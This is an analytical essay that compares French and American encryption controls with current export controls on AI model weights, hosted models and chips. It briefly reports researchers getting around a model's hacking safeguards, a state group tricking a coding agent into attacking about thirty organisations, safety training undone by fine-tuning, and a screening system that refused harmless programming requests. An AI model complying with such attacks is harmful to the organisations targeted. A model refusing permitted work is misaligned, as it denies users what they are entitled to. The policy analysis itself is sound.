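Bradner, a columnist for the American magazine *Network World*, reported that the French announcement itself made this point, calling it futile to try to keep encryption from criminals because the technology was too widely available. Jospin's text does not say this, and gives no reason for the law's failure. But someone close to Jospin did give *Le Monde* a reason, which was that an internet user could download powerful encryption tools in a few minutes. The same person compared escrow to making a householder with a good lock leave a spare key at the police station.

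This source also told the newspaper that only one escrow body had met the security requirements. That body was Tritheme, a subsidiary of the defence company Thomson-CSF, which won approval in September 1998, so the newsletter's count of one was right. A handful of others expected approval within days of Jospin's speech. Desvignes said in the ARCSI lecture that about twenty candidates had come forward, and he has always maintained that the scheme never had time to prove itself. More escrow bodies would have made it easier for companies to obey the law, but they would not have made drug traffickers deposit their keys.

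The weaker half of the argument was the claim by Jospin's circle that the police in Germany and the United States managed well without escrow because they had effective means of decryption. That cannot have been true of well-made products with 128-bit keys. A French computer-crime investigator told Le Monde that the work would become "Mission impossible", with weeks of waiting for experts to read each intercepted message. The government was giving up access it might have had to the messages of careless criminals and law-abiding people, and it probably understated that loss.

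Diffusion also doesn't explain the timing well. PGP had been on the internet since 1991, and everyone who followed the subject knew about it by the time Parliament passed the escrow law in 1996. Between then and 1999, the escrow scheme barely got started, while the commercial case for relaxing the controls and the fear of espionage both grew. Foreign software made the controls less useful and therefore easier to give up, but ministers still needed a reason to do so.

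### The American export controls

Diffie and Landau give diffusion a larger role in their account of the United States. For decades the United States classed encryption products as munitions and required a licence for each export. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. Companies therefore tended to build what they could export and sell it at home too. As a result, export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States.

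Software that had no such company behind it was harder to control. PGP used keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government did not dispute that the constitutional right to free speech protected a book. Open-source software, whose authors share the source code freely, was a larger problem because loose groups of programmers around the world wrote it, so there was often no manufacturer to hold responsible. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, foreigners could add it themselves.

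The US government also tried escrow. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold the keys. It adopted Clipper as a standard, but few people chose to use it.

The internet meanwhile created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but it would not be secure enough as long as its makers had to keep it weak for export. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration relented before the full House voted. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor, and companies could export widely sold products after a single review. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did products for protecting large communications networks, which are the main target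 of American interception. Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise, and it left the intelligence agencies with much of what they cared about most.

Diffie and Landau judge that the policy as a whole succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They attribute its end chiefly to private companies' growing need for security, with the loss of control over software as one cause among several. Citing them for the view that national limits fail once software spreads leaves out most of their argument. They also observe that only a tiny share of the world's communications was encrypted even after the controls had gone, because encryption was hard to build into other systems and few customers would pay for it. People could get strong encryption long before most of them used it, and a government that could influence what manufacturers built in by default still had a great deal of power. The United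 States had that influence because its companies dominated the world market, while France could only threaten to keep products out of its own market.

### States that kept their controls

A survey by EPIC, the American privacy group that Rotenberg worked for, found that by 2000 governments that wanted online commerce were reversing decades-old rules. France was joining the majority that let people use encryption freely. But *Rapport Cryptography and Liberty 2000*, a summary for French Linux users (Foxy, 2000), noted that the survey still put Iran, Iraq, Russia and China in its most restrictive category. EPIC had also given Britain a worse rating for planning its own escrow scheme.

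The spread of encryption software did not by itself compel governments to repeal their laws. PGP was no harder to copy in Moscow than in Paris, yet Russia and China still had controls comparable to France's old ones in 2007, when Barel listed them. Keeping those laws did not mean they worked well, as the French ban had shown.

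## What the French case implies for controls on AI models

PGP was a file that people could copy and run at home, so the French ban had little effect on private users. Some AI models are also distributed this way, but others never leave their developers' servers, and the history of encryption is a much less reliable guide to controlling those.

### Weights and servers

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers its developer adjusts in training until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, but the resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on.

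A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) distinguishes this from fully open-source software, and a developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data secret. The companies behind the strongest American models publish neither. Users send requests to the company's servers, which run the model and return an answer. Because users of such a hosted model never hold a copy, the company can record their requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model.

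Model weights are easy to copy but sometimes hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of national AI capability. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, but these weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, which is the combined memory of about eighteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Much smaller models run on ordinary computers, and Gomes notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people use them without a cloud provider that could monitor their use.

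### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first export control on model weights. Exporters would need a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

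The rule did not control open-weight models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, includes guidelines for approved data centres that were not meant to prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. The guidelines also allowed the centres to offer remote access to models, but operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them, to prevent anyone from secretly copying the weights. BIS was trying to contain files that had not yet spread, and it did not restrict those that had. French law before 1999 made no such distinction, so PGP needed the same authorisation as an unpublished program even though it was already public.

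The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. It did not argue that weights were impossible to contain. Since the rule never took effect, it provides no evidence about whether weights can be contained.

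### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The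 company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the export control temporarily blocked Americans as well.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Those models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no order to an American company could withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the capability that had caused the alarm was still available elsewhere after the order removed Anthropic's product.

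On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations it could now serve were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This resembles what SCSSI did in the early 1990s, when it let soldiers, police officers and some bankers use encryption, by criteria it kept secret.

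Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, and that the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then, Anthropic had added a screening system that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

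The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, cites three BIS opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The department had also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its order applied to Canadians. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

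Whether or not the order was legal, it stopped everyone from using the models for almost three weeks, apart from the exempted partners near the end. France never had that power over encryption. SCSSI could press an engineering school to take PGP off a public server, but it could not stop people from using the copies they had already downloaded.

### The 2026 rule on chips

Training and running large models takes chips that few companies can make, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said in November that a new rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the restrictions.

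The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. BIS counts linked data centres together, and centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

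A rough calculation shows how tight this is. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, 760 of them would take

10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about ten years, to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the 2025 rule. A cluster of 100,000, which Woodward and Rogoyski call the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, would take a month.

Export controls don't stop every chip. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US government also permits some sales. Among other conditions, a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits licensed exports of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. But smugglers have to move each chip physically, whereas a single copy of PGP abroad could be duplicated for everyone.

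The November rule also formally removed the 2025 control on weights, which BIS had left unenforced for eighteen months.

### The encryption parallel

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models directly with encryption, using the American export controls as their example. They argue that those controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software while industry pressure grew, and they see the same problem in open-weight models. They cite Diffie and Landau's book on the subject, but Diffie and Landau judged the controls less harshly in their 2005 paper.

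Gomes similarly argues from recent evidence that no single country can contain models that are already public, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards unmonitored places. This fits what happened in France, where uncontrolled products of doubtful quality spread while the official scheme stalled.

Woodward and Rogoyski discuss satellite navigation, which is a better precedent for hosted models than French encryption. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by funding their own systems. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In 1999 France had worried about Americans listening to its messages, and French companies could address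 that by installing encryption software. A substitute for a leading AI model is far harder to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion and report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models.

| | Encryption software in France | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of control | Supply, import and use of programs | Use or distribution of published weights | Access to a service |
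| Cost of a substitute | Low: one programmer released PGP | Nothing if another published model will do | Hundreds of millions of dollars for an equal, nothing for a weaker open model |
| Recall of copies | Impossible | Impossible | Unnecessary, since users hold none |
| Detection of use | Possible on a network, hard on a home computer | Hard on private machines | Possible through the company's records |
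| Main burden | Law-abiding firms and institutions | Law-abiding firms and institutions | Every customer who loses access |
| Harm if control fails | The state cannot read some messages | Attackers gain a capable tool with removable safeguards | Attackers gain a stronger tool until the company stops them |

The company's records help only if somebody notices the misuse in time. A Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them by the time Anthropic detected it in September 2025. Anthropic could see what the group was doing, but if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have had a record.

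The harms also differ in kind. Encryption protects its users, and the French state objected that it protected criminals too. A model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner repair them or help an attacker break in. A failed control on AI could therefore have worse consequences than a failed control on encryption. That is a reason to try harder to control AI, but it doesn't make copied weights any easier to recall.

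### Limits on what residents may run

Because France restricted its own residents, its experience is most relevant to national rules about which models residents may use. The European Union's AI Act is a mild example. As Gomes describes, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk. The provider then has extra obligations, but people who only use the model do not need the state's permission.

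A ban on running certain foreign models would be a closer match to the French restrictions, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the response. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish between a service operated from an adversary's territory and published weights that an American firm runs on its own machines. Two days later, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones.

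If the French precedent is any guide, such a ban would work mainly against organisations that the authorities can find. Companies, universities and cloud providers would comply, and individuals who already had the weights would keep them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that depend on foreign models to keep lawfully obtained copies in case they later lose access.

A ban could reduce domestic use of the largest open models much more than France reduced the use of PGP. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, but Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, and most people with access to one either work for an institution or rent it from a cloud company. A ban would have little effect on the use of smaller models and none on attackers abroad, who would keep using Kimi K3 against American companies that could no longer test their defences with it. French companies made a similar complaint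 in the 1990s.

### Two kinds of number

The French key-length limits and the American training threshold were both proxies for what officials cared about. French officials wanted to be able to read messages, and BIS wanted to keep powerful models from rivals of the United States. Both numbers become outdated as technology improves. Faster computers let officials break longer keys, so a fixed key-length limit becomes stricter than it needs to be. Better training methods produce powerful models with less computation, so a fixed training threshold misses more of them.

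The 40-bit limit on key length became stricter in practice as computers improved, because people who obeyed the law had less protection each year from thieves and foreign agencies as well as from the police. This created pressure to raise the limit, and raising it to 128 bits removed the problem.

A fixed training threshold grows looser. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods alone halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take

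10²⁶ ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

two years later, well below the limit in the American rule. To keep covering equally capable models, BIS would have had to go on lowering the number, and each reduction would have covered more developers. AI has no known equivalent of 128 bits either, a level beyond which more makes no practical difference.

Training computation also doesn't reflect changes that people make to a model after training. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Key length was an imperfect proxy for the strength of encryption too, since a careless implementation could weaken any cipher.

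The June order avoided the problem of proxies by naming two products, but other developers could not know what would prompt a similar letter to them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria once it has determined which capabilities concern it.

### What a delay of months is worth

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the gap is still large on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 conducted jointly by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Another test simulated an attack on a company network that took 32 steps to complete. The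 leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten.

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

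Delaying the spread of encryption by a few months would have done little for the French state, which wanted to read messages indefinitely. Someone who obtained a good 128-bit program did not need next year's version. AI models, however, keep improving, so a country that restricts its newest ones may stay ahead of its rivals even though each model's advantage soon disappears. This is a reasonable argument for controlling chips and guarding unpublished weights, and the history of encryption does not refute it.

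Having a better model does not help much against an attacker who needs only a good enough one. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is a serious threat when an attacker can easily make many attempts, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. How much a delay helps against such attackers depends on whether defenders use the time. If they fix a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it, the benefit lasts after the model has spread. Trusted partners were given Mythos 5 first so that they would have this kind of head start, though Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The June order also interrupted this work, because the partners too lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.
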